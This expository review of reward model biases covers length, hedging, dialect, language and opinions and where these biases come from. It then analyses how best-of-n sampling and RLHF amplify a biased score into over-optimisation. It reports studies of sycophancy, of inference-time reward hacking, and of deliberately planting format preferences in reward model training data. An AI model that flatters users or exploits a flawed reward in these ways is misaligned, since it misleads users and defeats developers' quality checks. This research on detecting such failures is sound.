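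The disagreement was greater for jargon and vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs, and they chose the jargon-filled or vague version far more often than people did. For list formatting the disagreement was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too, so a model with a strong preference for lists could be matching human preferences accurately. With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error for each percentage is up to about 10 points for any one model. All four models also learned from the same data, so the results apply more to one training recipe than to reward models in general.

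Fein and colleagues also found a weaker stylistic effect, in which scores correlate with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models.

### Dialect and identity

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 non-programming items from the original RewardBench and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers. Every model ranked the translated answers less accurately than the originals, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

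A drop in accuracy shows that the models serve speakers of the dialect less well, but not that the dialect itself lowers the score. To test whether it does, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matched texts. All 17 models scored the translated versions lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the score difference. However, the translation software could be responsible for part of this. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the sound-based translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and a reward model might give unnatural text a lower score in any dialect.

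Results on human-written text support this doubt. Mire and colleagues collected 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly from Twitter, with mainstream English versions written by people. Nine models significantly favoured the African American Language versions, six favoured the mainstream ones, and two showed no clear difference. These texts have no prompts and look little like chatbot answers, so they aren't a clean test either. The loss of accuracy on translated text is fairly well supported, but it remains uncertain whether reward models penalise the dialect in general.

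Even when the prompt had been translated into African American Language, all 17 reward models scored a mainstream English answer higher than one in that dialect. Whether this is a bias depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

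Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested identity more crudely, by adding a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer. Gender statements reversed 15.2% to 35.2% of correct choices across the seven models, and race statements reversed 18.0% to 55.0%. These reversals are hard to interpret as prejudice, because the models may have lowered the score simply because the statement was irrelevant. A chatbot has no gender or race, and mentioning either is odd in an answer about arithmetic. Comparing "I am black" with "I am white" would isolate the effect of the group named.

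### Language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using human translations of RewardBench. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text online. A language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of the web pages in a large public crawl. Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi scored near the top, and English scored lowest.

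A developer who uses one cut-off score for every language may accept far more answers in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score for each model and type of task. The share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, even though the models often ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly within each language. The rejected answer in one pair, which accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", failed the cut-off in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

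The study scored only the rejected answer from each pair in this comparison, so the result has two possible explanations. The reward models may score Hindi answers higher regardless of quality, or they may be worse at detecting flaws in bad Hindi answers. If the second is right, good answers in Hindi should score no higher than good answers in English, and might score lower. Under either explanation, more bad answers would pass a safety filter.

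The effect may not matter for best-of-n sampling. The prompts were translated along with the answers, so a constant bonus for Hindi could be an offset between prompts, which doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to get higher rewards by switching languages. That would require the bonus to depend on the language of the answer when the prompt stays the same, which this experiment didn't test.

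### Opinions

Questions about politics or personal values have no correct answer, so Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose answers the scores resemble. The study covered seven reward models, all older than the Skywork-V2 generation. Each model scored every option in a multiple-choice question, and Yang converted the scores to shares that add up to 100%, using exponentials as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang then measured how closely these shares matched the proportions of people who chose each option, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

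Reward models' agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM, a collection of conversations and feedback from people in many countries. On a set of American opinion surveys, the models tended to agree on which demographic groups they matched better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling the reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference, and often worsened the match with that group.

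The conversion to shares makes these results difficult to interpret. Two options whose scores differ by 0.1 receive 52% and 48%, while a difference of 3 gives 95% and 5%. A reward model whose scores are close together therefore produces nearly even shares on every question, and will match any group whose members are divided. This could raise a model's overall figure without any similarity of opinion. It could also make several models match the same groups most closely, if those groups are more divided. Yang's evidence that the models differ from one another is stronger than the evidence that they share the views of Southerners.

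Yang's stereotype tests, which have labelled answers, also showed no common pattern across models. Two usually scored a stereotyped sentence above its opposite, while several others showed little preference. Christian and colleagues traced differences in values among newer reward models partly to the base model, with those built on Llama leaning towards agency and those built on Gemma towards communion.

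### Results by feature

The sizes below are in different units, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean a stronger bias than in another.

| Feature | Direction | Size | Reward models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a correct mathematics solution | DeBERTa favours long; the four newer models favour short | Accuracy up 34.2 points for DeBERTa, down 7.5 to 25.0 for the others | 5 (Fein and colleagues) |
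| Length of open-ended answers | Towards long | 12.5% to 38.2% of correct choices reversed | 7 (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) |
| Hedging a correct answer | Against the hedge | Accuracy down 9.4 to 30.6 points | 5 (Fein and colleagues) |
| Position of the correct option | DeBERTa favours the last; the others favour the first over the last | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 27.7 points across slots | 5 (Fein and colleagues) |
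| Wrong suggestion from the user | Towards the user | 23.7% to 63.3% agreement | 5 (Fein and colleagues) |
| Jargon and vagueness | Towards both | Contradicts the human majority on over half of pairs | 4 (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| African American Language | Lower scores on machine translations; mixed on human-written text | Ranking accuracy down 1 to 7 points on machine translations | 17 (Mire and colleagues) |
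| Language of prompt and answer | Higher scores for languages with less text online | Pass rates differ by up to 43 points | 4 (Zhou, Resck and colleagues) |
| Match with survey opinions | Similar ranking of groups across models | Overall match of 0.732 to 0.930 | 7 (Yang) |

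## Where reward model biases come from

A reward model can acquire a bias from the people who labelled its training data, from the way the answers in that data differ, or from the pretrained language model it was built on. The source matters because collecting more comparisons does little to reduce some of these biases.

### Annotators' preferences

People miss more errors in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Excluding refusals, crowdworkers found errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers but only 2.2% of the authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the authoritative ones. The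 researchers concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation is weaker evidence because good answers may sound more assertive.

The cleanest experiment on length is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which measured trust. Participants saw a model's answer with a long explanation, a short one or none, and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant gave a random correct answer more credence than a random incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. People who trust an answer more will presumably choose it more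 often, though the experiment didn't ask them to choose.

Agreement earns higher ratings too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one on other people's disputes and one on conflicts from the participants' own lives. In both, participants rated answers that took the user's side 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On a separate set of factual questions, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement kept 81.9% accuracy when a simulated user pushed back, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. But people who used it were less satisfied than those who used the other versions, by 0.47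 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. They may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not significantly raise ratings.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. A longer answer is better if the extra text contains something the reader needs, although *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives examples in which longer answers add speculative details and more factual errors. Confidence is worth rewarding when it tracks accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement is fine when the user is right, but it is harder to defend in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on other people's disputes. They chose disputes in which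 online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the flattering answers also made participants less willing to imagine apologising or making amends.

A reward model trained on raters' choices learns their biases too. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the endorsement scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) attribute any systematic bias in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback. This is right for an idealised model that recovers the raters' preferences exactly, but real reward models have other sources of bias.

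### Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons

Annotators who care only about correctness can still produce a biased reward model, because the answers they compare differ in many ways at once. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model with 50 features to two preference datasets. In one dataset, "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of +0.170 and "provides minimal detail and context" had a weight of −0.172. These features are nearly opposites, so a different fit could have divided the weight between them differently.

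The preferences a dataset can reveal also depend on which answers its builders pair. If both answers in every pair had the same length, for example, the labels could not show whether annotators prefer longer or shorter answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely studied datasets.

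In a toy dataset of four comparisons, each chosen answer is correct and 100 words longer than the rejected one, so it is ambiguous whether correctness or length explains the choices.

| Question | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra, 120 words | Sydney, 20 words |
| 7 × 8 | 56, 150 words | 54, 50 words |
| Author of *Emma* | Jane Austen, 180 words | Charlotte Brontë, 80 words |
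| Chemical symbol for gold | Au, 210 words | Ag, 110 words |

Let the score be $r = a\,c + b\,\ell$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. In every comparison, the chosen answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the chosen one is 100 words longer. The chosen answer therefore always leads by $a + b$, and the training loss depends only on that sum. Every rule with $a + b = 3$ gives each label a probability of 95% and has the same loss, including the rule that scores only correctness ($a = 3$, $b = 0$) and the rule that scores only length ($a = 0$, $b = 3$).

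In a fifth comparison, a correct 50-word answer (the largest planet is Jupiter) beats a wrong 250-word one (Saturn). The chosen answer's lead is $a - 2b$.

| Scoring rule | Lead in the first four | Lead in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for correctness | 3 | 3 |
| 3 per 100 words | 3 | −6 |
| 1.5 for correctness, 1.5 per 100 words | 3 | −1.5 |
| 5 for correctness, −2 per 100 words | 3 | 9 |

The single new comparison contradicts both the length rule and the even blend, which a million more comparisons like the original four would not have done. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity doesn't depend on sample size.

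However, the rule that penalises length fits the fifth comparison best, so this comparison doesn't establish that length is irrelevant. Ruling out that rule takes a different kind of pair, such as two correct answers of different lengths on which raters split evenly. Such a pair pulls $b$ towards zero.

With only the original four comparisons, the result of training depends on the starting values of $a$ and $b$. Each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If both start at zero, the model ends up with the even blend. If $b$ starts 2 higher than $a$, the model ends at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2.5$, and its score depends mostly on length. Real reward models have billions of parameters and messier data, but they also have a starting point, which is a pretrained language model. Length is also much easier to compute than correctness, and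 Christian and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks trained by gradient descent learned simpler patterns first.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

In 2025, researchers had several reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

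Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, for the best or worst thing in 54 phrasings. They ranked the models' scores for words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for agency and communion. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

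Llama-based models lean toward agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten top-scoring tokens across the full vocabulary. The averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, and 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They compared how probable Llama and Gemma make each token as an answer. As with DPO's implicit reward, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, here one that would turn Gemma into Llama. Raw ratios can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted each by its average probability:

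$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

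The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical settings and data so that only the starting model differed. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from a Skywork dataset. Others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap.

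Even that amount wasn't enough for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap from both others remained after about 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

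These results concern one-word answers, and the training runs updated only a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model than full retraining would. Still, the results fit the toy example well. Few preference pairs are likely to depend on whether freedom is better than love, so training probably does little to change the preference a model started with.

### How curation can reverse a bias

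Developers who know that a reward model favours long answers can add training pairs in which the shorter answer wins. If annotators compare 1,000 pairs of equally correct answers that differ by 100 words and choose the longer one 600 times, the fitted weight on length is $\ln(600/400) \approx 0.41$ per 100 words. If careful readers would have chosen the longer one only 550 times, because some of the extra text is useful and some is padding, the right weight is $\ln(550/450) \approx 0.20$.

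Adding 91 pairs in which the shorter answer wins would bring the weight to about 0.20. Adding 200 brings it to zero, so longer answers no longer get the credit they deserve. Adding 400 makes it $\ln(600/800) \approx -0.29$, so the reward model penalises length. The developer can't see the target of 0.20 in the data, and so can't tell from the training loss when the correction has gone too far.

The fifth comparison in the toy dataset had a similar effect. Pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one teach a model to value correctness, but they also fit a length penalty. A large model can also learn to apply that penalty to only one kind of text. If most of the added pairs came from mathematics, it could give long solutions lower scores and still favour long answers to general requests.

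Fein and colleagues suspect such an overcorrection in the newer reward models that penalise verbose mathematics solutions. The mechanism is plausible, but they compared finished models, and testing it directly would require training the same model with and without the curated pairs.

### Whether more preference data would help

More labels from the same annotators would only strengthen the biases the reward model learns from them. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and incentivised annotators instead, which should help with errors that people miss through haste but may do less about the preference for flattery. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment had no stake in the disputes they read about, yet they rated flattering answers 9% higher, the same margin as people discussing their own disputes.

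When features such as correctness and length overlap in the training data, the kind of comparison matters more than the number of comparisons. The useful pairs are those in which the correct answer is shorter or less confident than the wrong one, but annotators are most likely to mislabel these pairs. Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem, because the developer can label the pairs without asking anyone which answer sounds better.

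Training on more comparisons is the best-supported way to counter inherited values, since it shrank the difference between Llama and Gemma. Some developers already use far more than 100,000 comparisons. Skywork, for example, trained its V2 reward models on 26 million, selected from a pool of 40 million. Christian and colleagues didn't test those models, so we don't know whether data on that scale removes the leaning or leaves some of it, as happened with Qwen. They also measured only a few dimensions of value, and a dataset large enough to override the base model on one of them may contain almost nothing about another.

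## What best-of-n sampling does with a biased score

Best-of-n sampling makes a reward model's bias more visible as $n$ grows, because the highest-scoring answer tends to have both good quality and the feature the reward model favours. If the feature is harmless, the chosen answer still improves with $n$, but more slowly than it would with an unbiased score. If the feature does damage in large amounts, or the reward model gives a few bad answers very high scores, the chosen answer's true quality can rise at first and then fall.

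### Why taking the maximum magnifies a bias

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt contain a bulleted list, and lists don't affect quality. Quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score equals the answer's quality, plus 0.5 if the answer contains a list.

Lists then appear in 66% of the answers that score above 1, 75% of those above 2 and 82% of those above 3. The bonus is the same size at every score, but it matters more among high scores because excellent answers are rare. A plain answer needs a quality of 3 to score 3, while an answer with a list needs only 2.5, and more than four times as many answers reach 2.5 as reach 3.

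Drawing more samples makes the returned answer more likely to come from this upper range. The chance that it comes from the top 1% of scores is 1% with one sample, 15% with 16 and 92% with 256. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive the exact distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about $n u^{n-1}$. With 16 samples, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely, one at the 90th becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

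Shapira and colleagues use the same weights to calculate how far selection shifts any feature $g$ of the answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, u^{n-1}\big).$$

The covariance is taken over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. It is zero if every answer has the feature or if none does, so a reward model that gives lists higher scores has no effect on how often the selected answer contains a list if all the candidates do. As $n$ grows, $u^{n-1}$ approaches zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so the shift depends almost entirely on those answers.

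### The KL bound

The weights also show how far best-of-n moves the policy as a whole. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the returned answers. Among those answers $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long replies, but it can be far too high for short ones. If a policy answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples the system draws.

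The bound on KL divergence holds for any reward model, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small bias. If the score depended on length alone, the highest-scoring of 256 samples would be about 2.8 standard deviations longer than average, with a KL divergence of at most 4.55.

The returned answer outscores a fresh one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for 16 samples and 99.6% for 256. This is because each of the $n+1$ independent answers is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh one does so with probability $1/(n+1)$. These are wins by the proxy reward, and the rate of wins on true quality may be much lower.

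### A harmless feature slows improvement

Let the score be

$$r = q + b\,s,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a harmless style feature such as length, and $b$ is the strength of the bias. Assume that $q$ and $s$ are independent standard normal variables among answers to one prompt. Write $m_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.34 for 64 and 2.83 for 256.

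The score has variance $1+b^2$, so the expected highest score is $m_n\sqrt{1+b^2}$. Quality supplies 1 part of that variance and style supplies $b^2$ parts. For normal variables, an answer with score $r$ therefore has an average quality of $r/(1+b^2)$ and an average style of $b\,r/(1+b^2)$. Selection uses only the score, so the same averages apply to the winner:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{b\,m_n}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

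With 16 samples, selecting with an unbiased reward model would yield an answer 1.77 standard deviations above average quality. At $b = 0.5$, quality rises by 1.58 standard deviations and style moves by 0.79. At $b = 1$, both change by 1.25. At $b = 2$, quality rises by only 0.79 while style moves by 1.58.

Even with a strong bias, expected quality keeps rising with $n$, because $m_n$ rises and the divisor is constant. However, a biased reward model needs more samples to reach the same quality, about 100 at $b = 1$ compared with 16 for an unbiased one.

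The factor $b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ is the within-prompt correlation between score and style, so we can use a measured correlation to make a rough forecast of how much selection shifts style. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between score and length for the Llama-based Skywork model on general requests. If scores and lengths were roughly normal, choosing among 16 samples would lengthen the returned answer by about $0.13 \times 1.77 = 0.23$ standard deviations, and choosing among 256 would lengthen it by 0.37, which are both fairly mild effects.

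### An example in which true quality falls

The result changes if the feature does harm in large amounts. Suppose $q$ is accuracy and $s$ is length relative to the typical answer, again independent and standard normal. The reward model's score is $q + s$, but true quality is

$$v = q - 0.4\,s^2.$$

An answer that is slightly too long loses little, but one that is 2 standard deviations too long loses 1.6. Very short answers lose just as much, but the reward model rarely gives them the highest score.

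From the previous formulas with $b = 1$, expected accuracy and expected length both equal $m_n/\sqrt{2}$. The expected penalty also depends on how much length varies among the winners. Given the score, length has a variance of one half, so the penalty averages $0.2 + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[M_n^2]$, where $M_n$ is the maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Expected true quality is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}} - 0.2 - 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[M_n^2].$$

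| Samples | Average score | Average accuracy | Average length penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0.17 |

True quality peaks at about 20 samples. It falls to roughly −0.03 at 1,000 and −0.46 at 10,000, which is worse than not selecting at all. The score and the accuracy both rise throughout, so a developer who tracked either would see no problem. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even though the reward model's bias is the same at every $n$. Increasing $n$ mostly improves the chosen answer's accuracy at first, but later it lengthens answers that are already too long.

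### Noise, bias and rare errors

Random noise in the scores lowers the gain in the same way as a harmless bias. If $s$ is noise unrelated to any feature of the text, the formula for expected quality doesn't change. But only the bias produces a consistent pattern over many prompts, such as longer answers, that a policy fine-tuned on the selected outputs could learn.

Both also make the winning score overestimate true quality. In the example above, the average winner of 16 samples scores 2.50 but has a true quality of 0.37. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

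Rare answers with badly wrong scores do more harm when $n$ is large. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 contains some odd text that the reward model scores above everything else, and these answers are of average quality. The chance that a batch contains at least one of them is 1.6% with 16 samples, 23% with 256 and 63% with 1,000. If the reward model scores all other answers perfectly, expected quality is 2.20 with 64 samples, 2.19 with 256 and 1.19 with 1,000. As $n$ grows further, it falls towards zero, the average for a single answer. An audit of 500 randomly sampled answers would have a 61% chance of including none of the faulty ones.

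*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has light tails (very large errors are extremely rare), strong optimisation can raise true value without limit. If the error has heavy tails, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while its true value stays about where it started. Most of the paper's results concern training with a KL penalty, but the same contrast appears when only answers that score above a high threshold are kept, which is closer to best-of-n.

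### The rise and fall in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI made the best-known early measurements of over-optimisation. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then selected answers by a proxy's score and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

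The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation removes it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. The worked example behaves similarly, since its benefit grows roughly with $d$ and its penalty with $d^2$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more selection.

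Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under Gao and colleagues' assumptions the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so past the point where extra length helps. Their set-up probably understates the problem with human preferences, because if the gold model has itself learned to reward confident errors, its score counts them as improvements.

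Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail at large $n$. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ between score and true quality on the reference policy's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model can have a mean squared error of 0.01 if it scores 99% of answers perfectly and makes the worst possible error on the other 1%. A batch of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one of those misscored answers. More generally, an error confined to 1 in $n$ answers can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ while the mean squared error stays at $\varepsilon^2$.

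Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy has two parts. Up to constants, for sufficiently large $n$ and true quality between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The coverage $C$ measures how rarely the reference policy produces the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time and the ideal policy gives only those correct answers, $C$ is 10. As $n$ grows, the left-hand term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, while the right-hand term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain an answer with a badly wrong score. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the loss is about that large for some combinations of task and reward model. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every reward model fails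 at large $n$.

They also tested four reward models by drawing 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with single answers.

| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
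| Llama-based, 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the smallest reward model made answers worse, and its drop in accuracy on MMLU was barely larger than the margin of error. The other three improved accuracy on every task even with thousands of samples, though some may have done better at a smaller $n$.

A more recent experiment found steeper falls. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with an OpenAssistant reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BigBench-Hard from 17.3% to 1.7%. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, where guessing should do much better than 1.7%, so the reward model was probably selecting responses with no usable final answer. Yu and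 colleagues used this reward model because it did better on GSM8K than two small Skywork-V2 models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters). Accuracy also rose and then fell with those two models.

### Planting a preference for a format

These experiments show that selection can go wrong, but not that one known bias causes the harm. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately added a bias to the training data and tracked its effect on the selected answers.

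In one experiment, researchers started with 71,600 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and removed those containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer used the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the format. A reward model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

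| Planted pairs, as a share of the training data | Chose bold | Chose list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, the planted data amounts to at most about 500 pairs. One likely reason so few were enough is that the rest of the data didn't contradict them. Zhang and colleagues had removed the other examples of the format, and the two answers in each planted pair differed only in format. The same number of pairs might have less effect in a dataset where formatted answers are often rejected.

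The best-of-n test used up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a reward model whose training data included 0.7% planted bold pairs and 1.4% planted list pairs, the share of returned answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Planted pairs made up more than 1% of that data, so this test falls slightly outside the paper's headline claim of "less than 1%". The reward model trained without planted data also increased both formats, though usually by less. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a bias that filtering missed, or better answers that happen to use lists.

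A rise of nine points is small for a reward model that chose bold in 83% of matched pairs. Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests this may be partly because nearly all or nearly none of the candidates use bold on many prompts, so selection can't change its frequency much. Differences in content also affect the choice.

Training can increase the use of the format much further, because the policy learns to produce more of it. Zhang and colleagues used the same doubly planted reward model in three training methods, starting from a version of Llama that seldom wrote bold text. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Online DPO used the same number of prompts in three rounds, and the updated policy wrote new answers each time. The third method was PPO, a common reinforcement learning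 algorithm for RLHF.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The difference between offline and online DPO is consistent with the effect of selection compounding over rounds. In the second round, the reward model selects among answers from a policy that already uses more bold text, and the policy then trains on those selections.

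However, the table has no matching online run with a reward model trained without the planted pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from those pairs. Zhang and colleagues also list another team's online DPO model, which started from the same Llama version and reached 41.5% bold text without planted pairs. Its reward model may also have favored bold text.

The extra formatting did not clearly make the policy less capable. After online DPO, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, while scores on harder mathematics and programming changed by less than a point. In these runs, bold text looks more like the harmless feature in the Gaussian example than the damaging one.

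### When best-of-n still helps

Setting $g$ to true quality in Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that best-of-n improves on a single answer exactly when true quality is positively correlated with $u^{n-1}$ among the policy's answers. For small $n$, the reward model only has to rank better answers higher on the whole. For large $n$, the highest-scoring answers have to be good, and average accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence that they are.

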